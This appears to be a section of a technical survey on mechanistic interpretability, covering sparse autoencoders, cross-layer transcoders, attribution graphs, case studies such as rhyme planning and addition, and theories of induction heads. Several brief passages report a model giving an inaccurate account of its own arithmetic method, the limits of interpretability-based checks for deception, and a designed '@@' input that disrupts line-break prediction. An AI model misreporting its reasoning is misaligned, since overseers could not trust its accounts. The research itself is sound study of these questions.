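In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds of request. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues had earlier found a similar result for identifying a word's first letter. No feature in DeepMind's published autoencoders did as well as a linear probe.

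Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that the comparison favours probes because it starts from a concept already defined and labelled. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. To find out why a model fails on certain inputs, a researcher could scan the active features for an unexpected cue, then test it by changing the inputs. The features don't need to be unique for this purpose, and a second dictionary would be useful if it suggested different cues. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

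This is a sound defence of using autoencoders to generate hypotheses, and Gorton's curve detectors are a successful example. But accepting it means giving up the original goal of a complete list of features. Without one, a safety check could not rely on having found every feature related to deception. Absorption also means that even a well-labelled feature can miss cases for no obvious reason.

### Regularities in the dictionaries, and what explains them

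Sparse autoencoders have produced several regularities that theorists could try to derive. One is that reconstruction error falls predictably as the dictionary grows. In the eight GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, it fell from 2.72 with 768 entries to 1.14 with 98,304. The first doubling removed 18% of the error and the last only 6%, whereas a simple power law would remove the same share each time. Assuming an irreducible error of 0.9, the remainder shrinks by 23–28% with each doubling. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws that include an irreducible error, using autoencoders for models up to GPT-4.

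The calculation for weak superposition in the previous section gives a possible explanation. If a dictionary captures the most common features and misses the rest, and the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*<sup>−1.4</sup>, each doubling of the dictionary's size removes about 24% of the error. But the exponent 1.4 is chosen to fit the observed error. To turn this into a prediction, someone would have to measure how common the features are without using the dictionary.

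The floor in reconstruction error needs a separate explanation. Engels and two colleagues found in 2024 that a linear map could predict about half of the error from the activation, so the error is not just random. Curved features may partly explain why large dictionaries do less than expected. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath adapted a model from research on how networks improve with size, and showed in 2025 that an autoencoder can keep using entries to represent smaller and smaller pieces of one curved feature. The autoencoder may then represent far fewer distinct features than it has entries.

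*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a dictionary can represent a curved shape. It can use a small group of directions whose combinations cover the space around the shape, or many directions that each mark a place along it. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, for example, three directions 120° apart can rebuild every point with at most two active at once. Rotating all three by 10° works just as well, so training runs with different seeds should find different features even though the circle is the same.

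These results explain more about autoencoders than about the models they are used to study. Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty, and the limits that Hindupur and colleagues found follow from the shape of the encoder. Ernst Abbe's work on diffraction was likewise a theory of the microscope rather than of cells, and it helped him design better lenses. SpaDE and the pooled dictionaries are similar attempts to improve the autoencoder.

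A theory of deep learning would have to derive the features from the language model's data and learning rule. The closest example is the circle formed by the model's representations of the weekdays, which the statistics of text can explain. The autoencoder was useful there mainly for suggesting where to look, since researchers can plot the circle without one by averaging the model's activations for each day.

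## Circuit tracing through replacement models

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but it doesn't show how later layers use them. The MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing this. A feature usually feeds into many neurons at once, and because each neuron is nonlinear, the feature's effect depends on those neurons' other inputs.

In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a way around this called a transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Researchers can replace the layer with the transcoder and study the transcoder's features instead of the layer's neurons. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues did this for every MLP layer of a language model and called the result a replacement model.

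### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If *x*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the stream at layer *ℓ*, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

*a*<sub>ℓ</sub> = JumpReLU(*E*<sub>ℓ</sub>*x*<sub>ℓ</sub>)

*ŷ*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *D*<sub>1→ℓ</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + … + *D*<sub>ℓ→ℓ</sub>*a*<sub>ℓ</sub>.

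The matrix *E* holds the directions that features read, and the matrices *D* hold the vectors they write. Training minimises the squared difference between *ŷ*<sub>ℓ</sub> and the true MLP output, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues trained up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

The toy network from the first section illustrates the remaining steps. Its neuron receives (2, 3, 1) and adds (2, 0, −1) to the stream. Suppose a transcoder replaces the neuron with one "American presidents" feature, which reads the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so its activation is 3.6. If the feature writes (0.5, 0, −0.25) times its activation, the output is (1.8, 0, −0.9). The missing (0.2, 0, −0.1) is added back as a constant error term, so that the replacement matches the original exactly on this prompt.

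Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns, so the head keeps its weights of 0.75 and 0.25 whatever happens to the features. They do the same with the divisors in the rescaling step. Every remaining influence is then a simple multiplication, and the contributions add up:

| From | To | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Barack" | Presidents feature | 1.2 |
| "President", through the head | Presidents feature | 2.4 |
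| "Barack" | Logit for "Obama" | 2 |
| "President", through the head | Logit for "Obama" | 3 |
| Presidents feature | Logit for "Obama" | 1.8 |
| Error term | Logit for "Obama" | 0.2 |

The first two rows add up to the feature's activation of 3.6, and the other four add up to the logit of 7. A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph.

A real model's graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths and remove the least influential nodes. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. They then group similar features by hand.

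Freezing attention leaves part of the computation unexplained. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't explain the interesting part, namely why the model attended to that token.

The last step is to test the graph in the original model. The researchers usually reverse a group of features, replacing each activation with its negative, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. With attention frozen, fixed weights determine the direct connection between two features, so an intervention is almost certain to confirm it. Effects further along the chain are better evidence, especially effects on the model's output.

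### How closely the replacement matches

Output fidelity is the share of inputs on which the replacement and original models give the same most likely next token. It was 50% for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model, run without error terms or frozen attention. The test left out easy tokens, covering only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

With error terms and frozen attention, output fidelity on the chosen prompt is 100% by construction, so it is uninformative. It is more useful to measure how much of the influence on the output starts in error terms, because nobody can interpret those. On one prompt about patent examiners, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% started in error terms. With ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, they could trace only 37%.

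In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

Mechanistic fidelity is stricter. It requires that, for a given set of interventions, the same change in both models has the same effects at every later point. The toy network fails this test. If we raise the third number in the stream by 1, the neuron's activation falls from 4 to 3, because the neuron reads that number with a weight of −1. The neuron's contribution to "Obama" then falls from 2 to 1.5. In the replacement, the contribution stays at 2 because the presidents feature doesn't depend on the third number. The two models therefore compute the answer differently, even though they agree exactly on the original prompt.

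Ameisen and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement by perturbing features in both models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The graphs are therefore fairly good for identifying which features affect which, but poor for estimating the exact size of distant effects.

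### Other routes to the same output

Training can cause a transcoder to learn the wrong mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per input: |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with the first three numbers equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer. A simplified version has the activation

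ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> − 2)

and writes it to the first three outputs. On the repeated input the activation is 1, and the outputs are correctly (1, 1, 1). The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it uses one feature instead of three. But if the first input drops to 0.9, the original network gives (0.9, 1, 1) and the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder has memorised something that the original never did.

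One possible remedy is to penalise differences between the two models in how their outputs respond to small changes in the input. When Olah added this penalty in this example, the memorising feature disappeared. He presents these results as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where superposition should blur these responses.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a circuit by skipping its intermediate steps. Suppose one layer detects *A*, the next computes *B* from *A*, and a third computes *C* from *B*. A cross-layer feature for *A* can write the outputs for all three layers. The replacement then needs one active feature instead of three, and its graph shows *A* acting directly on *C*. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small logical model with a known circuit and finds that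 common sparsity penalties can encourage it.

Language models show signs of the same problem. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for the country that goes with Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, and a graph in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but hides the reinforcement. The 2026 paper also reports preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. By the standard of the second section, a path that appears with only one kind of transcoder may be an artifact.

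### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku write a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The second line ended with "a starving rabbit". Since the model produces one token at a time, they expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of that line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons.

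To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated one for "green". The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They also injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature while the model processed 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the corresponding word. One line that had ended with "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

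These tests measure the text the model writes, so the near-automatic agreement between connected features can't explain their results. The injections are weaker evidence of what the model normally does, because Ameisen and colleagues often had to use activations well above a feature's usual range. The intervention works only at the line break, which is stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder misses some plans.

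A finished couplet looks the same whether the model planned it or improvised, so reading the output could not have shown which it did. Planning could develop in training because the loss on "rabbit" depends, through attention, on activations at the line break, so gradient updates can train the model to prepare for the word there. This argument shows only that planning is possible, and can't be used to predict which models will plan or how often.

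### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has parallel paths. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to estimate a sum of about 92. Another combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5, and together these results give 95.

When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model output 98, which keeps the original tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, but by the same reasoning it should have given 92. These results therefore support the separation of the paths better than they support the exact arithmetic of the interventions.

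When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1, but that was not the method it had used.

The most convincing evidence came from texts that were not explicit addition problems. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

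Nikankin and colleagues had already found part of this without tracing. They studied neurons and found that language models add numbers with a collection of rough rules. The graphs also showed the connections between those rules, and in particular the "lookup table" features that take a pair such as 6 and 9 and pass on a property of the sum.

Ameisen and colleagues can partly explain why such features exist. Before its nonlinear function, a neuron or transcoder feature adds a contribution from each of the two numbers. Writing its input for *a* + *b* as *f*(*a*, *b*), this gives

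*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4).

If a feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. A single step therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" from the two numbers, and the network needs an intermediate step.

This is a derivation from the architecture, and it applies to the original neurons as well as to the transcoder. It does not explain why training led the model to use last digits and rough sizes as the intermediate step. Theorists have made more progress with small networks trained only on addition, which a later section covers.

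### Counting characters to the end of a line

Line breaking is the strongest case so far in which an explanation followed a trace. A model can predict where each line will end in text with a fixed line width, such as emails and scanned articles. To do so, it has to count characters, although it receives only tokens.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first tried to understand how Haiku does this with probes and patching alone. They made little progress, partly because they had not known to separate the current position in the line from the line's total width. An attribution graph showed these as different features. The model combines them to estimate how many characters remain, then compares the estimate with the length of the next word. (The graph's features came from a crosscoder, a related kind of sparse dictionary, and the researchers also traced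 which pairs of features made the important heads attend.)

Ten features represented the position in the line, each active over its own range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. This suggested that the features marked places along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variation. When, within these six dimensions, they replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count, the model's line breaking changed accordingly.

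The model does not store the count along a straight line, but someone using only a linear probe might have concluded that it does, because the probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

The curve has a peculiar property. Activations for nearby counts are similar, those for somewhat more distant counts point partly in opposite directions, and those for still more distant counts become similar again. Gurnee and colleagues explain this "ringing" with the same mathematics that arranges the days of the week in a circle. As a small example, take 12 positions around a circle, and suppose that each should have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with the rest. This pattern is a sum of waves, in which the wave with *k* cycles has the weight

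1 + cos(30° × *k*).

The largest weights are 2, 1.87 and 1.5, for zero, one and two cycles. A model with only five dimensions does best to keep these waves, since the constant wave needs one dimension and each of the others needs two. The similarity between positions *d* places apart is then proportional to

2 + 3.73 cos(30° × *d*) + 3 cos(60° × *d*),

which gives the following values after rescaling:

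| Places apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired similarity | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best in five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The ringing is what remains when a model squeezes many distinct positions into a few dimensions.

The curve also lets the model compare two counts. If the model stored position and width as single numbers, an attention head could only multiply them. For a width of 50, positions 42, 49 and 60 would give 2,100, 2,450 and 3,000, so the product would keep rising instead of peaking near the end of the line. With the curve, one matrix can rotate every position along it by the same amount. Gurnee and colleagues found a head that does nearly this, so that each position lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full.

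A single head can't bend its output much more than its inputs already bend, so the researchers predicted from this account that there would be more heads of this kind, and they found them. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the summed outputs of several heads distinguish all the values.

The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to design an input that disrupts it. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in files that record changes to computer code, where the symbol marks a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted the attention of these heads and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Of 180 two-character insertions, most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that had a large effect also resembled code.

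The mathematics fits the real curve well. Waves capture at most 10% less of the variation than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions, even though the theory leaves out how the ranges clearly widen as the count increases. The theory assumes a desired pattern of similarities and a fixed number of dimensions without deriving either from the text or the learning rule, so it explains the form of the solution better than it explains why training finds it.

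Some of the theory predated the trace. Olah had predicted similar ripples, and Gorton had observed them in the curve detectors of InceptionV1. In Haiku, however, researchers used the graph to work out where to look after probes and patching had failed. Position features had nearly the same ranges in crosscoders of different sizes, unlike the many features in the previous section that changed from one dictionary to another.

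Other researchers have tested how far the result extends. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three open models. They found similar curves when a model could work out the quantity from the token's identity. Quantities that required combining information across positions or extracting meaning had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. The rotation was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B, which suggests it depends on the architecture. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. A general theory would also have to explain these differences between quantities and between models.

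### Taking the weights apart

Replacement models can mislead because they imitate the original network. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the network's own weights. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues listed such methods among alternatives that had succeeded in small settings. That year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey of Goodfire published a version that splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. The simple matrices are trained so that, on any given input, most of them can be scaled down by random amounts without changing the output.

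In Olah's absolute-value network, the natural decomposition has one component for each input number. The repeated input would still need three components, because a matrix that reads only one direction can't respond to three numbers separately. A memorising component like the transcoder's would also need another component to cancel it, because the components must sum to the original weights. This makes memorisation much harder, but it doesn't guarantee a correct decomposition.

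A matrix can be written as a sum of simple matrices in many ways, so the decomposition still depends on the data and the training objective. The weights are also partly arbitrary because, as Olah points out, one can scale a neuron's input and output weights in opposite directions without changing what the network does.

Attribution graphs and parameter decomposition leave out different things. An attribution graph omits how attention patterns form and whatever the error terms contain. It also normally omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and a graph of active features alone can't explain a hallucination that results from this suppression. Parameter decomposition can include the attention weights and needs no error terms if the components add up exactly. But a list of components doesn't show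 what each one means or how they produced a particular answer, and researchers have much less experience using parameter decomposition on large models. Part of Linsefors's evidence about MLP layers came from a parameter decomposition method.

Weight components are useful to a theorist because the learning rule acts on weights. Equations like those of Saxe and colleagues describe how weights change, so a theorist could try to calculate when a given component should form. A similar calculation for a transcoder feature would also have to account for how the transcoder was trained.

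## Induction heads and theories of in-context learning

Theorists have tried harder to calculate how induction heads form than how any other network component does. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues described such heads in 2021, in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. The heads soon became the leading explanation of in-context learning, in which a model uses material in its prompt to get better at a task without any change to its weights.

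### Matching and copying

Suppose a model's input is "red owl blue fox red". If the pattern repeats, the next token is "owl", and two attention heads in different layers can together produce this prediction.

The earlier one is a previous-token head. At every position it attends to the token just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at "owl" then contains both "owl" and the information that "red" came before it.

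Attention heads choose where to attend by taking dot products between a query, computed from the stream at the current position, and keys, computed from the stream at each position so far. The induction head's query contains the current token, while its keys contain the preceding tokens. If a match scores 4 and anything else scores 0, the result is:

| Token | Preceding token, as written by the earlier head | Score for the current token "red" | Attention after softmax |
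|---|---|---|---|
| red | none | 0 | 1.7% |
| owl | red | 4 | 93.2% |
| blue | owl | 0 | 1.7% |
| fox | blue | 0 | 1.7% |
| red | fox | 0 | 1.7% |

The induction head then adds a vector to the residual stream that raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. If full attention to a token raised its logit by 5, the logit for "owl" would rise by about 4.7.

A single standard attention layer can't do this because its scores depend only on the tokens at the two positions compared, not on whether "owl" came after "red". With two layers, the rule works for any tokens, even in random sequences that never occurred in training, so the model isn't looking up memorised word pairs.

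*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 also produces this behaviour in another way, in which an earlier head copies the position of the previous "red" and the induction head attends one place further on. The paper includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who replaced the heads' attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss caused by removing that head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The idealised patterns therefore describe the previous-token head almost completely but leave out part of what the induction head does.

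### Two scores and a bump

Olsson and colleagues could not read the mechanism from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. A head's prefix matching score is

the average attention from the second copy of a token to the token after its first copy.

To count as an induction head, a head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to. Testing on random tokens rules out heads that only predict which words usually go together.

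They measured in-context learning for the whole model as

loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token,

averaged over many texts. A more negative score means that the model benefits more from the extra context. A drop of 0.4 nats, the unit for losses based on natural logarithms, means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

The study covered 34 transformers with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion weights. In the standard models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training and somewhat earlier in the small models. In the same window, the benefit of context rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. The training loss also had a small bump, where it briefly fell faster than before. Standard one-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little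 in-context learning.

No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the bump, and small models trained only on books showed it too. Olsson and colleagues examined how the models' predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* had changed. The models had become better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Copying explains this new mistake, whereas a general improvement would not.

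A detailed enough plot of the loss shows the bump, and the in-context learning score can also be computed from losses alone. Researchers had to examine attention patterns to find that particular heads form at the same time.

### Causal evidence in small models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Their six lines of evidence are much stronger for small models:

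| Evidence | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | Correlational, with only 14 or 15 snapshots per model |
| Changing the architecture moves both | Causal | No large model tried |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Not done |
| The same heads perform more abstract tasks | Not the main concern | A few examples |
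| The known mechanism should help prediction | Shown from the weights | Plausible, but the weights are too complex to read fully |
| Large models behave like small ones | Not applicable | Analogy |

In the small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues considered the ablation evidence only suggestive for small models with MLP layers, where a head can also affect the output through neurons.

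Ablating a head after training can't show that its formation gave the model the ability in the first place, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. The architectural experiment bears more directly on this. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before:

*k*<sub>j</sub> → σ(α)*k*<sub>j</sub> + (1 − σ(α))*k*<sub>j−1</sub>,

where training sets α and the function σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. This gives an induction head the information it would otherwise need from an earlier layer. If induction heads drive the transition, one-layer models should now have one, and deeper models might have it earlier. Both happened.

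The altered one-layer model acquired in-context learning even though it had only one attention layer, and so no others to combine it with. This also weakens, at least for small models, the rival explanation that the bump marks when a network learns to combine its layers in general, with induction heads as just one consequence.

The most interesting evidence from large models comes from a few heads in a model with 13 billion weights. One attended to the right word when the model translated between English, French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type, compared with the 25% expected if it had attended equally to four equally common types. Both heads also passed the test on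 random tokens. These examples show that the mechanism can extend to items that are similar rather than identical, but they don't show how much in-context learning depends on it.

### Why training produces a previous-token head

Olsson and colleagues suggested that researchers could use the bump to connect circuits to the mathematics of training, and they cited the exact solutions of Saxe and colleagues as an example to follow. Simon and colleagues describe a similar division of labour in deep learning, comparing interpretability to biology and their own learning mechanics to physics. Theorists soon began working on the connection that Olsson and colleagues had proposed.

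Bietti and colleagues started in 2023 by treating weight matrices as associative memories. If the vectors *u*<sub>i</sub> are nearly perpendicular and have length 1, the matrix

*W* = Σ *v*<sub>i</sub>*u*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>

turns each *u*<sub>i</sub> into approximately *v*<sub>i</sub>, so it stores a list of pairs. An induction head needs three lists. One links each position to the position before, another links "preceded by red" to "red", and a third links "owl" in the stream to the logit for "owl".

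Bietti and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which most tokens followed fixed pair statistics, while a few trigger tokens had a new successor in each sequence. The networks learned the fixed statistics first. Of the three lists of pairs stored in the weight matrices, the output list formed first and the list of positions last. In a simplified setting, they proved that one gradient step on each matrix, in that order, is enough to store the pairs.

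Nichani, Damian and Lee asked in 2024 why the first layer should choose the previous token at all. In their task, each token depends on one earlier token, its parent. The parent's position follows the same rule in every sequence, but the probabilities linking parent and child change, so the model has to estimate them from the context. Their proof covers a simplified two-layer transformer that learns one layer at a time. In outline:

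1. The first layer starts by attending equally to all earlier positions. The second layer starts with a weak tendency to match the current token against whatever the first layer has written.
2. Suppose the first layer moves a little attention from position *i* to an earlier position *j*. The second layer can then use the pair of tokens at *j* and *i* as an example of what follows what. This lowers the loss only if the token at *j* helps to predict the token at *i*.
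3. The gradient for this change therefore depends on the mutual information between the two tokens, which measures how much one of them reveals about the other.
4. Any other earlier token is connected to token *i* only through its parent. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, it can't reveal more about token *i* than the parent does. Gradient descent therefore moves attention to the parent.

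A small case shows how the gradient singles out the parent. Take sequences of two symbols in which each token repeats its parent with probability 0.9. One common measure of mutual information then has these values:

| Parent | 1 place back | 2 places back | 3 places back | 4 places back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous token | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| The token two places back | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.41 |

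(This uses one fixed process, whereas the proof averages over many.) The derivation gives the familiar previous-token head in the first row and, in the second, a head that attends two places back, which nobody had needed to explain. Nichani and colleagues trained transformers on various such structures and found that the first layer's attention matched them. The new prediction succeeded, but on artificial tasks that closely resembled the one in the proof, and words in ordinary text don't have a single parent at a fixed distance.

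### Why the change is abrupt

Edelman and colleagues studied ordinary Markov chains in 2024, where each symbol depends only on the one before and every sequence has its own probabilities. The best simple estimate, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes it, is

P(*j* after *i*) ≈ (number of times *j* follows *i*) / (number of times *i* occurs).

In the sequence "a b a a b a b a", "b" has followed "a" three times out of four, so the estimated probability that "b" comes next is 75%. A cruder method, which counts symbols regardless of order, would give "a" 62.5%, because five of the eight symbols are "a".

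The networks first gave every symbol the same probability, then used the crude count, and finally switched rapidly to counting pairs. Edelman and colleagues suspected that relying on the crude count delayed the switch to counting pairs. They tested this by training networks on chains in which all symbols are equally common in the long run, which makes the crude count useless. These networks learned to count pairs sooner.

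In 2023, Reddy studied why induction heads form abruptly, using a task where a network sees labelled items and must label a new one. An induction head can solve this task by finding a similar item and copying its label. Reddy fitted a small model of the head's formation and traced the abrupt change to three nested operations, which the network learns in sequence. As a rough illustration, if the strengths of three steps multiply and each step works at 10% of full strength, the whole chain works at 0.1%. Doubling the strength of one step then adds only 0.1 percentage points. If the other two already work at 90%, the same doubling adds 8.1 points. Improving one step therefore has little effect until the others work well.

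An experiment on language models supports the idea that the jump comes from the training dynamics rather than a sudden change in the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training texts had most influenced the induction heads and found them spread evenly throughout training. Influential texts from before or after the transition also worked when the researchers moved them into the window where the heads form. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the texts in that window.

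The four theories have derived the circuit, explained why its parts depend on one another, and made predictions that held in small networks. They don't show how the statistics of web text would make the bump come after a few billion tokens. Theorists are still working on the transition, and *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses a Bayesian theory to study how copying heads emerge. A later section uses the local learning coefficient to examine the bump again.

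### Function vector heads

This explains how induction heads form, but whether it also explains in-context learning depends on what the term means. Olsson and colleagues defined it as the drop in loss between an earlier and a later position in the context. Many researchers instead mean few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt.

One of their own results suggests that the two are different. After the bump, the score was about 0.4 nats for every model, from a two-layer transformer to the one with 13 billion weights. Large models predict better at every position, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens, so the score does not measure it. Olsson and colleagues could not explain why the remaining benefit was so constant.

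Two research groups found another mechanism for few-shot learning, the function vector, which represents a task such as giving the opposite of a word. If researchers add this vector to the residual stream, the model performs the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later compared the heads that supply function vectors with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

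Researchers located function vector heads by activation patching. For each task, they averaged a head's output over prompts with ten correct examples. Then they shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold", and replaced the head's output with the saved average. If this raised the probability of the right answer from 10% to 35%, the head would score 0.25 on that task.

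The top 2% of heads by function vector score had no overlap with the top 2% of induction heads in seven of the models, and only 5–15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. Removing the strongest induction heads would therefore also remove some heads that carried function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function vector heads by removing heads of one kind while keeping the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced it severely, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than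 function vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, though the difference shrank as size increased.

This explains much of the disagreement with earlier work. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing the top induction heads greatly reduced few-shot performance, but such studies had not controlled for the correlation. The new ablations also have limits, since a small effect can mean that other heads compensated. Function vector scores were also very low in Llama 2, and Yin and Steinhardt could only guess why.

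Induction heads may still be necessary during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads became noticeable around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually. Many heads that became function vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their new role developed. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function vector head turn into an induction head.

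They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more effective function vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because their attention spreads over more tasks. The first idea doesn't explain heads that carried function vectors without ever having behaved like induction heads. The second doesn't easily explain why function vector heads with low induction scores matter so much. A direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function vector heads still appear.

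*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same order of appearance in differently trained models. It also found that models that are deepened during training by duplicating layers, or that run the same layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads. The importance of induction heads therefore depends on how a model is built as well as on its size.

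The theories of induction heads still explain a real circuit well, but that circuit now seems to account for less of few-shot learning than it seemed to when the theorists began. Their derivations also don't cover function vectors.

### Gradient descent inside the prompt

Another theory of in-context learning started from a mathematical result. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer without the softmax can perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt while the network's weights stay fixed.

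Suppose the prompt contains inputs *x*<sub>i</sub> with answers *y*<sub>i</sub>, and the task is to find a vector *w* for which *w*·*x*<sub>i</sub> is close to *y*<sub>i</sub>. Starting from *w* = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error gives

*w* = η Σ *y*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>,

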